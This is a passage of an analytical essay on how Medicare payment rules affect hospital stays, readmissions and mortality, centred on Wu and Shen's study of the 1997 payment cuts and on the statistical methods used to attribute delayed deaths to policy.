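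The one-year follow-up is unusually long for research of this kind, but the result is less precise than it appears. About 3 in 1,000 of these babies died within 28 days. The estimates rule out that birth after midnight reduced deaths by more than about 5 percent within 28 days, or by more than about 13 percent within a year. But birth after midnight gave only a quarter of the babies another night, so the limits per additional night are about four times as wide. An additional night could still have reduced deaths by 20 percent within 28 days, or by roughly half within a year. The babies whose stays changed were also mostly healthy. Almond and Doyle cite work by Evans and Garthwaite, who found that minimum-stay laws substantially benefited newborns who were likely to need long stays.

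The same dilution affects recent evidence on older patients. Medicare covers a stay in a nursing facility only after at least three consecutive days in the hospital. It suspended this rule during the COVID-19 emergency and restored it on May 12, 2023. AJMC's *Medicare’s 3-Day Rule Reinstatement Lengthened Hospital Stays Without Cost, Outcome Benefits* describes a Brown University study that compared about 332,000 hospitalizations in the four weeks before that date with about 338,000 in the four weeks starting that day. The rule's return raised the share of hospital stays that lasted at least three days by 1.13 percentage points overall, and by 5.57 points among patients who went on to nursing facilities.

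Deaths and readmissions within 30 days did not change. Brown University's *Study finds outdated Medicare rule delays nursing care, wastes hospital resources* (2026) presents this as evidence that the longer stays brought no health benefit. But only about 1 patient in 90 stayed longer because of the rule. If the extra time had saved the lives of one in 50 of those patients, a very large effect, deaths among all patients would have fallen by only about 0.02 percentage points. Even a comparison of 670,000 hospitalizations would be unlikely to detect that. The results are strong evidence against the rule as a way to save money, since use of nursing facilities did not fall either, but they are weak evidence on whether an extra day matters to the few patients whose discharge changed.

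### Readmissions after shorter stays

Medicare's reduced payment for early transfers at first covered only transfers between hospitals. CMS originally paid a daily rate, equal to the full price divided by the typical stay for the diagnosis group. If the typical stay was six days, a hospital that transferred a patient after two would receive a third of the full price. A later rule covers transfers to nursing facilities and similar care, but hospitals still receive the full price in many diagnosis groups, according to *Impact of Expanding the Hospital Transfer Payment Policy for Early Discharges*, a project of the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG).

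*Does Reducing Length of Stay Increase Rehospitalization Among Medicare Fee-for-Service Beneficiaries* (Unruh, Trivedi and colleagues, 2013) used the introduction of this later rule as a natural experiment. It examined 2.1 million hospitalizations from 1999 to 2005 and tracked readmissions for 30 days. Shortening the stay by one day raised readmissions by 1.56 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.30 to 2.82) among patients who had a heart attack with major complications, and by 0.81 points (0.03 to 1.60) among those who had a kidney or urinary infection without major complications. It showed no increase among patients with heart failure, a heart attack without major complications, or a kidney or urinary infection with major complications.

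It is hard to explain medically why complications seem to make early discharge riskier after a heart attack but safer after an infection. The infection finding in particular may be chance, since it is not surprising for one of five groups to show a result that barely excludes zero. Unruh and colleagues report that stays fell immediately after the rule took effect, which is also odd because a rule that pays less for early transfers should lengthen stays. If hospitals changed which patients they sent to nursing facilities, that change, rather than the shorter stays, could explain the change in readmissions.

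Evidence from other countries is similarly mixed. Japan introduced daily payments to reward timely discharge. Kunisawa, Fushimi and Imanaka (2016), in *Reducing Length of Hospital Stay Does Not Increase Readmission Rates*, followed Japanese hospitals from July 2010 to March 2014 and found no increase in readmissions after surgery for early-stage stomach, colon and lung cancer. In Italy, *Hospital length of stay and 30-day readmissions in older people* links a gradual shortening of stays over 20 years to higher readmission rates. The older Italian patients were probably frailer than Japanese patients fit for cancer surgery, which may explain the difference. Neither comparison separates the effect of shorter stays from the effects of other changes over the same years, and neither finding concerns deaths.

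### A payment jump in long-term care hospitals

Some of the hospitals that were exempt from the fixed price in the 1980s later became a test of payment incentives. When Congress created prospective payment, about 40 hospitals, mainly former tuberculosis and chronic disease hospitals, kept patients so long that a fixed price would have ruined them financially. Regulators exempted hospitals with an average stay of at least 25 days. There are now more than 400 of these *long-term care hospitals*, and most are run for profit, according to *Provider Incentives and Healthcare Costs* (Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney, 2018).

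Medicare began moving long-term care hospitals to fixed prices in 2002. To stop them from collecting a large payment for a short stay, officials set a threshold for each diagnosis group at five-sixths of the typical stay, or about 23 days on average. A hospital earned about $1,380 a day before the threshold. Its payment jumped by about $13,500 on the threshold day, and it earned nothing more for later days. The rule meant to prevent early discharge therefore gave hospitals a strong incentive to keep patients until the threshold day and then discharge them.

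Hospitals responded to the new payments by discharging more patients on the threshold day, when the share of stays that ended rose from about 2 percent to 9 percent. There was no such jump under the earlier daily payments. Einav and colleagues excluded October 2002 to September 2007, when Medicare was phasing in the new system, partly because hospitals were still learning about the incentives. Patients who left on the threshold day tended to be healthier than those who left before it, and they were more likely to go home or to a less intensive facility than back to an acute care hospital.

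About 30 percent of patients in these hospitals die within 90 days of admission, so harm from badly timed discharge might be easier to detect among them than among newborns. Einav and colleagues counted deaths by day since admission, wherever the patient was, and found no change at the threshold. They could rule out an increase of more than 0.05 percentage points in the daily death rate, which was 0.6 percent. But only about 7 in 100 patients left on the threshold day because of the payment jump. If the harm was immediate and affected only those patients, their daily risk of death would have had to more than double to push the overall increase above that limit.

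A separate test allowed for slower effects. The threshold for a diagnosis group sometimes moved, typically by one day, as hospitals' average stays changed. Einav and colleagues used these shifts as an instrument for length of stay. Each one-day delay in the threshold lengthened stays by 0.3 days, but they found no significant effect on deaths within 30, 60 or 90 days of admission. The 2016 draft *Provider Incentives and Health Care Costs* found that for-profit hospitals responded more strongly to the threshold, but found no effect on their patients' mortality either.

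For each additional day, the 95 percent confidence interval for 90-day mortality runs from 13 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients to 5 or 6 more. The benefit that Bartel and colleagues estimated for heart attack patients, 4 fewer deaths per 1,000, lies well inside that range. The two results are therefore compatible, although they are usually read as disagreeing about whether a day in the hospital matters. The studies also differ in where patients go after discharge. A patient who leaves a long-term care hospital usually goes to a nursing facility, where staff can notice that she is getting worse. Bartel and colleagues excluded patients who went on to inpatient care elsewhere, so their heart attack patients were more likely to be at home when they started getting worse.

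## Attributing later deaths to a payment cut

In the Balanced Budget Act of 1997, Congress cut Medicare's payments to hospitals but kept the system of paying a fixed price per stay. The act is therefore a test of what happens when hospitals have less money, and gives little evidence about the separate reward for early discharge. If patients die four years after a hospital cuts its nursing posts, those deaths don't appear in any year's accounts. The act is a good case for learning how to attribute such late harm because it hit some hospitals much harder than others, and Medicare's records run from before the cut to long after it.

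Wu and Shen (2011), in *The Long-term Impact of Medicare Payment Reductions on Patient Outcomes*, followed heart attack patients from 1995 to 2005. They describe the Balanced Budget Act of 1997 as the largest public payment cut since 1983. The act held annual price increases well below hospitals' cost inflation and reduced Medicare's supplements for teaching hospitals, hospitals with many poor patients, and unusually expensive stays. Researchers expected the inpatient changes alone to save Medicare $40 billion between 1998 and 2002.

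### Why before and after is not enough

At the hospitals that lost the most money from the payment cut, 24 percent of Medicare's heart attack patients died within 90 days of admission in both 1995–97 and 2001–05, so a before-and-after comparison would show no harm. Over the same years, the share fell from 23 to 21 percent at the hospitals that lost the least. If the first group would otherwise have improved as much as the second, the cut raised its death rate by two percentage points.

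Heart attack care was improving across the country. *Twenty-Year Trends in Outcomes for Older Adults With Acute Myocardial Infarction* reports that in-hospital mortality fell nationally from 15.4 percent in 1995 to 7.3 percent in 2014, though part of that fall must reflect the drop in the median stay from six days to three. As in the RAND study, better care could therefore hide harm from a change in payment.

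To attribute deaths to the cut, a researcher has to estimate how many patients would have died without it. The main research designs differ in where they get that number.

### Extending the earlier trend

An *interrupted time series* gets it from the past of the same hospitals. For a policy that starts at time T, the researcher fits

Y_t = a + b·t + c·After_t + d·After_t·(t − T) + e_t.

Here Y_t is mortality at time t, After_t is 0 before the policy and 1 from T onward, and e_t is random variation. The coefficient b is the slope before the policy, c is the jump in mortality when the policy starts, and d is the change in slope from then on. The key assumption is that without the policy, mortality would have continued along the old line, a + b·t.

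The method typically fails because the trend would have changed even without the cut, for instance when a new drug arrives or the easy improvements run out. Delayed harm makes this worse, since the researcher has to extend the old trend further. Wu and Shen have three years of data from before the cut. Suppose each year's mortality figure has a typical random error of 0.2 points. A line through three such figures, extended to 2003, would have a typical error of about 1 point, which is as large as the harm they eventually reported at 30 days. A longer history reduces that error, but the researcher still has to choose a starting date and a shape for the trend, and two time-series analyses of HRRP came to different conclusions about deaths.

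### Comparing hospitals with larger and smaller cuts

*Difference-in-differences* gets the missing number from other hospitals. With the 90-day figures above, the calculation is

(24 − 24) − (21 − 23) = 2 points.

The two groups may start at different levels of mortality. The key assumption, *parallel trends*, is that without the cut, mortality would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

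When a policy affects every hospital to some degree, a researcher can use the size of each hospital's exposure, D_i, such as the dollars it lost per patient:

Y_it = α_i + λ_t + β·D_i·After_t + e_it.

The term α_i is hospital i's fixed baseline mortality, and λ_t accounts for changes common to all hospitals in year t. The coefficient β is the additional change in mortality for each additional dollar lost. *Association between degree of exposure to the Hospital Value Based Purchasing Program* compared hospitals with different exposure to the program, which redistributes 2 percent of base payments partly according to deaths. The paper found no link between larger penalties and changes in 30-day mortality.

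This design typically fails when mortality trends at heavily exposed hospitals would have differed even without the cut. Teaching hospitals lost some of their supplements under the 1997 act, and they may also adopt new heart treatments sooner, which would hide some of the harm.

Comparing large losses with small ones requires a further assumption, which *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (2021) calls strong parallel trends. Mortality at lightly cut hospitals must change as it would have at heavily cut hospitals if they had received the light cut. Suppose that teaching hospitals can lose $600 per patient without harming patients, while losing $200 does harm patients at community hospitals. The comparison would then make bigger cuts appear to save lives. Checking earlier trends cannot reveal this problem, because no hospital had a cut to respond to before the act.

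The *event-study* form estimates a separate coefficient for each year:

Y_it = α_i + λ_t + Σ_k β_k·D_i·1[t = k] + e_it.

The term 1[t = k] equals 1 in year k and 0 otherwise, and the sum leaves out one year before the policy as a baseline. If trends were parallel, the coefficients for the other years before the policy should be close to zero. The later coefficients show how the harm develops. Separate yearly estimates are useful when harm is delayed because a single average over 1998–2005 would mix years of no effect with years of large effect.

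An event study assumes that trends are parallel in every year and that hospitals did not react before the policy began. It typically fails by giving false reassurance, since early coefficients can look harmless only because they are imprecise. A gap that widens by 0.15 points a year is hard to see over two years but exceeds one point after seven.

### Separating the cut from the hospital's response

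Hospitals partly control their own revenue. A hospital that records more serious diagnoses receives higher prices, and its patients also look sicker, which lowers its risk-adjusted death rate. Comparing hospitals by the revenue they actually lost would therefore mix the effect of money with the effect of record-keeping.

An instrument, Z_i, can separate them. Here it could be the loss that the new formulas would have imposed if the hospital had changed nothing. The researcher first predicts each hospital's actual loss from the instrument and then relates mortality to the predicted loss, P_i:

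D_i = π·Z_i + controls + u_i

Y_it = α_i + λ_t + β·P_i·After_t + controls + e_it.

With a single instrument, β is a ratio. If hospitals with $100 more in simulated cuts lose $50 more in practice, and their mortality rises by an extra 0.1 points, the estimate is 0.2 points per $100 lost.

The instrument has to predict the actual loss well, which researchers can check in the data. It must also affect mortality only through that loss. The method usually fails on this second condition, which can't be fully confirmed from the data. Using an instrument also doesn't remove the need for parallel trends. If hospitals with large simulated cuts were already heading toward worse results, the estimate will wrongly attribute some of that decline to the cut.

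### How Wu and Shen sorted the hospitals

Wu and Shen used about 1,400 urban hospitals that operated continuously from 1996 to 2000 and admitted at least 20 Medicare heart attack patients a year. For each hospital, they simulated the price per stay in 2000 under the act's formulas, holding its other characteristics at their 1996 values, and subtracted this from the price it would have received without the act. They chose 1996 because hospitals could have begun to respond as soon as the act passed in 1997. Their other instrument was Medicare's share of each hospital's patients in 1996, because the same price cut costs a hospital more when more of its patients are on Medicare.

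With these two measures and some other hospital characteristics, they predicted how far Medicare revenue per discharge (counting discharges of all patients, whatever their insurer) fell behind cost inflation between 1996 and 2000. The quarter of hospitals with the largest predicted losses became the large-cut group, which lost an average of $616 per discharge. The quarter with the smallest predicted losses became the small-cut group, although on average these hospitals gained $260 per discharge. The middle half had moderate cuts.

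They then measured deaths in the hospital and within 7 days, 30 days, 90 days and one year of admission, adjusting for age, sex, race, residence and 17 other illnesses. They compared how each group's mortality changed from 1995–97 to 1998–2000 and to 2001–05.

Wu and Shen call this a triple difference and say it controls for earlier trends. But the equation they report is an ordinary difference-in-differences with two later periods. It removes a constant difference between the groups. If the gap was already widening before 1998, however, the continued widening would be counted as an effect of the cut.

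### Deaths at the hospitals with large cuts

The table gives the change in mortality at large-cut hospitals since 1995–97, minus the change at small-cut hospitals, in percentage points. The standard error, in parentheses, measures chance variation. Researchers usually treat an estimate as distinguishable from zero if it is at least about twice its standard error.

| Deaths counted | 1998–2000 | 2001–05 |
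|---|---|---|
| In the hospital | −0.26 (0.30) | 0.32 (0.30) |
| Within 7 days of admission | 0.24 (0.26) | 0.73 (0.28) |
| Within 30 days | 0.09 (0.30) | 1.08 (0.33) |
| Within 90 days | −0.06 (0.37) | 1.36 (0.36) |
| Within one year | 0.12 (0.40) | 1.57 (0.42) |

In the first three years, the two groups did not differ detectably on any measure. In 2001–05, large-cut hospitals did worse than small-cut hospitals on every measure except in-hospital deaths. Wu and Shen stress that mortality at large-cut hospitals stayed level rather than rising, while mortality at small-cut hospitals kept falling.

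The harm appeared four or more years after the act, but more than two-thirds of the one-year gap in deaths was already present 30 days after admission. A 30-day death count would have caught most of it, provided that someone was still comparing hospitals that long after the act. The gap kept growing up to one year, unlike the excess Cutler found in the 1980s, so it doesn't look like deaths brought forward by a few weeks.

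If the cuts caused the gap, moderate cuts should have done less damage than large ones. The overall average implies that the moderate group lost roughly $150 per discharge, about halfway between the other two groups. Its estimated harm in 2001–05 was 0.78 points at 30 days, 0.84 at 90 days and 0.77 at one year. That is between half and three-quarters of the harm in the large-cut group, which fits the prediction reasonably well given the standard errors.

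Wu and Shen also estimated that a loss of $1,000 per discharge, about 21 percent of Medicare revenue per discharge in 1997, was associated with 1.33 more deaths per 100 patients at 30 days and 2.07 more at one year. They summarize this as a 0.3 percent rise in mortality for each 1 percent cut in payment. The figure is 0.2 percent in the version published in 2014, according to the blog Healthcare Economist.

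A simpler comparison in *Twenty-Year Trends* finds a far smaller effect. An extra $10,000 in payment for a heart attack stay in 1995 was associated with only 0.5 percentage points lower mortality at 30 days. Sicker patients bring higher payments, so this comparison probably understates the benefit of higher payments. It also covers payment for one kind of stay, whereas Wu and Shen measure Medicare revenue averaged over all of a hospital's patients. Still, Wu and Shen's estimate is more than 20 times as large per dollar, and much of the case for a large effect depends on the instrument.

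### Why in-hospital deaths missed it

Hospitals with large payment cuts shortened stays by about a quarter of a day relative to those with small cuts, which moved some deaths out of the in-hospital count. Wu and Shen offer this as part of the reason in-hospital mortality showed no effect, and they warn against using that measure to judge a payment policy.

Shortening stays by a quarter of a day can't have moved many deaths out of the hospital. Even if 1 percent of patients died each day around the time of discharge, which is a high rate, the change would have moved only about 0.3 deaths per 100 patients. Adding them back would raise the in-hospital estimate from 0.32 to about 0.6, close to the 7-day estimate of 0.73. At a lower daily rate, chance would have to explain more of the difference, which it easily could, because the in-hospital estimate has a margin of error of about 0.6 points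 either way.

### From the budget to the ward

The large-cut hospitals reduced staff quickly. Compared with the change at small-cut hospitals, they had the equivalent of 15 fewer full-time registered nurses in 1998–2000 and 20 fewer in 2001–05. By the same comparison, their annual operating cost per bed was about $15,000 lower in the first period and $68,000 lower in the second. Costs grew in both groups, from about $359,000 to $569,000 per bed at large-cut hospitals and from $389,000 to $700,000 at small-cut ones. Wu and Shen divide by the number of beds in 1996, so part of the later gap comes from hospitals expanding rather than spending more on each patient.

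White and Wu (2014), in *How Do Hospitals Cope with Sustained Slow Growth in Medicare Prices?*, found further support for the link between payment and staffing, using simulated price changes as instruments for Medicare revenue from 1996 to 2009. Not-for-profit hospitals fully offset lost revenue by cutting operating expenses, while for-profit hospitals took lower profits. Hospitals eliminated 1.7 full-time jobs for every $100,000 of lost Medicare revenue, and a third of those were nursing jobs, according to AJMC's *Hospitals slash labor costs to make up for lost Medicare revenue*.

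These results suggest a test of the link between staffing and deaths. If patients died because hospitals spent less on care, the harm should be larger at not-for-profit hospitals than at for-profit ones. Wu and Shen adjust for ownership but don't report the effect separately for each type.

The timing only partly supports their explanation. About three-quarters of the nursing gap had opened by 1998–2000, when no gap in deaths was visible, but the cost gap more than quadrupled as the death rates diverged. Wu and Shen suggest that hospitals still had some cushion in the late 1990s and that later cuts reached the resources needed for patients, which would be a case of a depleted reserve. But they did not measure the cushion, and a hospital in general decline could have both worse finances and higher death rates without one causing the other.

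### The studies that stopped in 2001

Earlier research on the act had mostly found little or no harm. *The effect of cuts in medicare reimbursement on hospital mortality* (Seshamani, Schwartz and Volpp, 2006) examined 370,017 hospital episodes in Pennsylvania from 1997 to 2001. Unadjusted 30-day mortality rose more at hospitals under greater financial strain, but the study found no consistent difference after adjustment.

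The end date alone could explain this result, since Wu and Shen also found no effect before 2001. The difference in payment cuts between high-impact and low-impact hospitals may also have been too small to cause a detectable number of additional deaths. By 2001 the act had cost high-impact hospitals 4.8 percent of their net revenue and low-impact hospitals 2 percent.

Kaestner and Guardado's result is harder to explain by timing. They studied hospitals whose Medicare payments changed by about 10 percent because officials reclassified their location, and found no meaningful effect, according to Healthcare Economist. Wu and Shen's estimate implies that a 10 percent cut would raise mortality by about 3 percent, or from 24 to 24.7 percent at 90 days. A study could miss an increase that small, but a null result is still evidence against a larger one.

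### Other explanations for the gap

The act's critics in the hospital industry won partial relief through laws passed in 1999 and 2000, which restored most of the annual price increases for 2001 and 2002. By 2002 most hospitals were back at their 1996 payment level. The death rates therefore diverged while payments were being restored, which complicates attributing the later deaths to the cut.

Wu and Shen reply that the new formulas for supplements were permanent, so a payment gap between the groups persisted even as payments to both grew. They recalculated the cuts through 2002, subtracting the restored money. The estimated harm shrank by about half a point, which is nearly half of the original estimate for 30-day deaths, but it remained statistically significant for large-cut hospitals.

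They also added each hospital's current Medicare and private payments to the model, and the results barely changed. This makes it less likely that payments in 2001–05 explain the difference in deaths. But it also counts against a persistent payment gap as the cause, because adjusting for current Medicare payments should then have removed some of the effect. The result fits better with lasting damage from the cuts of 1998–2000, or with a cause other than payment.

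Private insurance is another possible cause of the later deaths. Private insurers' payments to hospitals rose substantially from the early 2000s, and in 1995–97 privately insured patients made up 50 percent of discharges at small-cut hospitals but 43 percent at large-cut ones. The rise would therefore have brought more money to the small-cut group. Wu and Shen's adjustment for private payment per patient doesn't fully address this, because it leaves out how many privately insured patients each hospital had.

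This is also a problem for the instrument, because the 1996 Medicare share helped sort hospitals into groups. Wu and Shen report that their instruments passed the Sargan test, which checks whether the instruments are correlated with the part of mortality that the model leaves unexplained. Passing offers little reassurance here, because the correlation must be zero whether or not the instruments are valid. Their model gives every hospital its own average, so the unexplained part averages zero at each hospital over the years, and neither instrument changes from year to year. The reported test statistics are indeed zero to ten decimal places.

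In 1997, Medicare also merged the regions it uses to set physicians' fees, which raised fees in some areas relative to others and might have affected patients. *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?* (Clemens and Gottlieb, 2014) studies this change. If fees happened to fall where hospital cuts were large, the estimated effect of the simulated hospital cut would include the effect of paying physicians less. Wu and Shen don't adjust for physicians' fees.

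#### Older patients and fewer of them

The average age of heart attack patients rose 0.6 years more at large-cut hospitals than at small-cut ones. If 90-day mortality increases by one percentage point for each year of age, this shift would account for 0.6 points of extra mortality before any adjustment, compared with an estimated effect of 1.36 points. Wu and Shen adjust for five age groups and for recorded illnesses, which should remove most of this extra mortality, but not the part due to age differences within each group or to frailty that the billing records omit.

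Relative to small-cut hospitals, large-cut hospitals also treated 18 fewer Medicare heart attack cases a year in the first period and 23 fewer in the second, from a starting level of about 99. Staff who treat fewer heart attacks may become worse at treating them. But the act may have caused the loss of patients, since Radomski (2013) links Medicare price cuts to fewer elderly discharges and fewer staffed beds. Deaths from lost practice would then be part of the cut's effect, and adjusting for volume would wrongly remove them.

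Selection is the greater concern. If healthier patients went to other hospitals, mortality at hospitals with large cuts would rise even if the cuts caused no deaths. A researcher could avoid this by following everyone who lived in the area each hospital served in 1996, and keeping them in that hospital's group wherever they were later treated.

#### Better care at the other hospitals

Hospitals with large cuts stayed the same while those with small cuts improved, so a full explanation has to account for the improvement. Wu and Shen identify one remaining threat to attributing the difference to the cuts, which is that unmeasured quality gains after 2001 happened to be greater where cuts were smaller. They knew of no study that documented this.

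The study's data suggest how this could arise. In 1995–97, 67 percent of small-cut hospitals belonged to a hospital system, compared with 51 percent of large-cut hospitals, and systems can spread new practices among their members. The model adjusts for membership but holds its effect constant from 1995 to 2005.

The gap could also have been widening steadily since before the act. If large-cut hospitals had been falling behind by 0.2 points a year, the model would show a gap of about 0.6 points in 1998–2000 and 1.4 in 2001–05. The actual 90-day estimates were −0.06 and 1.36. The 2001–05 estimate matches, but the 1998–2000 estimate is a little under two standard errors below 0.6. The data are therefore some evidence against a steady drift but do not rule it out.

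### Evidence from other conditions

*Reductions in Medicare Payments and Patient Outcomes* (Shen and Wu, 2013) extended the heart attack analysis to include heart failure, stroke, pneumonia and hip fracture. Mortality trends at large-cut and small-cut hospitals were again similar through 2000 and diverged afterward. One-year mortality fell by 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points less at large-cut hospitals, depending on the condition. The difference was statistically significant for every condition except hip fracture.

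The Incidental Economist's *How Medicare’s hospital payment cuts are costly* reports estimates of the rise in one-year mortality for each $1,000 cut in payment per Medicare patient. Mortality rose by 1.36 points for heart attack (95 percent confidence interval 0.73 to 1.98), 0.93 for pneumonia (0.42 to 1.44), 0.80 for heart failure (0.28 to 1.32) and 0.65 for stroke (0.02 to 1.27).

Agreement across the five conditions makes some explanations less likely. For example, a new heart procedure that spread faster at small-cut hospitals could not easily explain pneumonia deaths. But the five results are not independent, because they come from the same policy, the same period and largely the same hospitals. Better management, richer private insurers or healthier patients at small-cut hospitals could affect all five conditions.

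Loudenback reports in *Medicare Payment Cuts Under the ACA May Come at a High Cost* that Shen and Wu estimate the lower payments caused 39,477 deaths and saved Medicare $7.26 billion, or roughly $184,000 per death. The Incidental Economist assumes that each person lost about ten years, the life expectancy of a typical Medicare member. People sick enough to be hospitalized with heart failure or a stroke probably had fewer years left. A one-year death count can't show how many, because it counts someone who would have died in month 14 the same as someone who would have lived another decade.

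*The Impact of Profitability of Hospital Admissions on Mortality* (Lindrooth, Konetzka and colleagues, 2013) compares 21 types of care, such as urology and heart surgery, within the same hospitals in 1997, 2001 and 2005, which avoids comparing strong hospitals with weak ones. The average margin of Medicare payments over cost fell from 21 percent to 1 percent, but it fell more for some types of care than for others. Thirty-day mortality trends were worse where the margin fell more, especially in types of care that had become unprofitable.

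The estimated effect is very large. The abstract gives it as 0.010 to 0.020 percentage points, but the simulations show an increase of about 2 percentage points, or roughly 100,000 deaths nationally, while total 30-day mortality in the sample was only 6.9 percent in 2005. Lindrooth and colleagues had 17 million discharges, but their national margins take only 63 values, one for each type of care in each year. Their standard errors treat the same type of care at different hospitals as independent, so they probably understate the uncertainty. Also, if patients in one type of care became sicker, both their mortality and the cost of treating them would rise. The higher cost would lower the margin, so lower margins would coincide with more deaths even if the payment rule did no harm.

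### What newer methods would add

Wu and Shen's study could be repeated with a separate estimate for each year from 1995 to 2005. The three-year baseline would then allow two checks on earlier trends, and Medicare records from before 1995 could allow more. Yearly estimates would also show whether deaths diverged suddenly in 2001 or gradually, which is not visible when the years are grouped into three broad periods.

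Passing such a check doesn't establish that trends stayed parallel. Rambachan and Roth developed a way to measure how badly the assumption would have to fail to overturn a result, and *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) discusses this kind of sensitivity analysis. Their approach limits each year's departure from parallel trends after the policy to M times the largest year-to-year departure before it. If the largest earlier departure was 0.2 points and M = 1, the groups could drift apart by up to 0.2 points a year, or 1.2 points between 1997 and 2003, for reasons unrelated to the cut. That would leave 0.37 points of the one-year estimate of 1.57 attributable to the cut, before any allowance for chance. Drift could account for all of the 30-day estimate of 1.08. Because the permitted drift grows each year, late harm has to be larger than early harm to pass the same test.

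Researchers can also calculate how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to reduce the estimated effect to zero. In the worked example in *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025), the factor would need to explain 8.76 percent of the remaining variation in the outcome and be about as strongly related to who was treated. For the 1997 act, a researcher could compare such a threshold with how much a measured factor, such as system membership, explains.

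Hospitals may also have reacted before the cut took effect. Wu and Shen count 1997 as a year before the cut, but Congress passed the act that year, and a hospital that froze hiring that autumn would distort the baseline. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (Fenaroli, 2026) gives bounds on the effect when both early reactions and unequal trends are possible.

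The per-dollar estimates raise a separate issue. Yu (2026), in *Two Margins in Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment*, shows that when some units adopt a policy later than others, a regression on the policy's size blends the average effect of being exposed at all with how the effect changes as exposure grows. Yu recommends reporting the two separately. The 1997 act reached all the hospitals in Wu and Shen's sample at about the same time, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with to estimate the average effect. Their data can show only whether larger cuts did more harm than smaller ones, and only if the two kinds of hospital respond alike.

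A researcher can also test outcomes that the cut should not affect, known as *negative controls*. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) cites work that treats difference-in-differences as a special case of this idea, in which mortality before the policy is the outcome the policy could not have changed. For the 1997 act, one possible negative control is the rate of fatal heart attacks among people who died before reaching a hospital. If that rate also diverged after 2001 between areas whose hospitals took large cuts and areas whose hospitals took small ones, the cause would probably lie in the population rather than in hospital care.

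Wu and Shen's check on age is close to a negative control, because worse nursing cannot make arriving patients older. Patients at hospitals with large payment cuts did become older, so something besides the quality of care was changing who was treated there. The 0.6-year difference is too small to show how much else about those patients had changed.

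## How hospitals responded to the readmission penalty

The payment cuts of 1997 applied to hospitals regardless of how they treated patients, but a hospital can lower its readmission penalty by changing what it does. *Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (Zuckerman et al., 2016) reports that the readmission rate for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia fell from 21.5 percent in 2007 to 17.8 percent in 2015. Researchers disagree about how much of that fall the penalty caused and how much of the hospitals' response helped patients.

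### The penalty formula

For each condition, CMS calculates an *excess readmission ratio*. It divides the readmissions predicted from a hospital's own record by the number expected if an average hospital had treated the same patients. A ratio of 1.10 means 10 percent more readmissions than expected. The federal regulation, in eCFR's *Adjustments to the Base Operating DRG Payment Amounts* (2026), turns these ratios into a penalty rate, which in simplified form is

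penalty rate = (1/B) × Σ_k b_k × max(0, ERR_k − m_k), up to 3 percent.

Here B is the hospital's total Medicare base payments during the scoring period, b_k is the part of B that came from condition k, ERR_k is the hospital's ratio for that condition, and m_k is the median ratio among its peers. Through fiscal 2018 the threshold was 1.0 for every hospital, according to HHS, the federal health department. CMS now compares each hospital with others that treat a similar share of patients poor enough to qualify for Medicaid as well as Medicare. It also multiplies each term by a factor that keeps Medicare's total savings the same as under the old threshold.

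Hospitals are penalized long after they provide the care being scored. Gupta (2020), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, describes a three-year scoring period followed by a penalty two years after it ends. Discharges from July 2008 through June 2011 determined the first penalties, which began in October 2012. More than half of that period had passed before Congress enacted the program, so hospitals had little chance to improve their first score. The maximum penalty was 1 percent in the first year and 2 percent in the second, and has been 3 percent since fiscal 2015. Starting with fiscal 2027, CMS scores two years of discharges instead of three.

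### One hospital's penalty

Suppose a hospital receives $50 million a year in Medicare base payments, or $100 million over a two-year scoring period. For simplicity, assume every peer median is 1.00 and ignore the savings factor.

| Condition | Stays in two years | Base payments | Ratio | Excess payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 400 | $3.2 million | 1.10 | $320,000 |
| Heart attack | 200 | $2.4 million | 1.05 | $120,000 |
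| Pneumonia | 500 | $4.0 million | 0.90 | $0 |

The excess payments total $440,000, so the penalty rate is 0.44 percent. CMS applies it to all the hospital's base payments in the penalty year, which costs the hospital about $220,000. The hospital's good record on pneumonia doesn't reduce the penalty, though it would have canceled $400,000 of the $440,000 if good results could offset bad ones. As Gupta points out, a hospital may therefore leave a successful department alone and concentrate on a weak one.

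A single readmission can cost a hospital far more than the price of a stay. If 20 percent of heart failure patients normally return, this hospital's expected number of readmissions is 80, and one fewer readmission lowers its ratio by 1/80. That removes $40,000 of excess payments, five times the $8,000 price of the original stay. The factor of five is one divided by the 20 percent readmission rate, a multiplier MedPAC identifies in its simplified version of the formula. Because consecutive scoring periods overlap, the hospital would save about $20,000 in each of two years.

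The $40,000 is an upper limit because CMS's statistical model pulls a hospital's result toward the average, especially when it has few patients. The incentive also disappears once the hospital's ratio falls to the median. But above the median, avoiding one counted readmission can save the hospital much more than the revenue it gives up, whether or not the patient is better off.

Gupta notes that total Medicare revenue roughly cancels out of the penalty, because it appears in both the penalty rate and the payments to which CMS applies that rate. The penalty therefore depends on the size of the penalized departments and their ratios, so researchers can't measure a hospital's exposure to it by Medicare's share of the hospital's patients, the measure Wu and Shen used for the 1997 cuts.

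### What the count leaves out

A readmission counts against the hospital that discharged the patient, even if a different hospital admits her. Planned readmissions are exempt, but this matters little because Gupta puts them at less than 5 percent of all readmissions. Only a patient's first readmission within 30 days counts, so after that the penalty gives the hospital no further reason to prevent another in the same period.

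The count also leaves out emergency visits that end with the patient going home, and *observation stays*, in which a patient may spend the night in a hospital bed while the hospital bills Medicare for outpatient care. *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays* (Wright, Parrish and colleagues, 2023) reports that the program misses about 23 percent of return hospitalizations within 30 days, and 18 percent of those involving its target conditions. It misses them because either the first stay or the return was an observation stay.

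Another CMS measure, excess days in acute care, counts the days patients spend in observation and emergency departments as well as in readmissions. It covers heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, and CMS will add diabetes. But the measure belongs to a program that CMS says pays hospitals for reporting data, so a bad result doesn't reduce payment.

### Fewer returns or fewer admissions

A hospital's readmission rate is the share of patients who return multiplied by the share of returning patients whom a hospital admits. If 25 percent of patients return and hospitals admit 80 percent of them, the readmission rate is 20 percent. If those shares fall to 24 and 75 percent, the rate falls to 18 percent. About 0.8 percentage points of that drop come from patients returning less often, and about 1.2 come from emergency departments admitting a smaller share of those who return.

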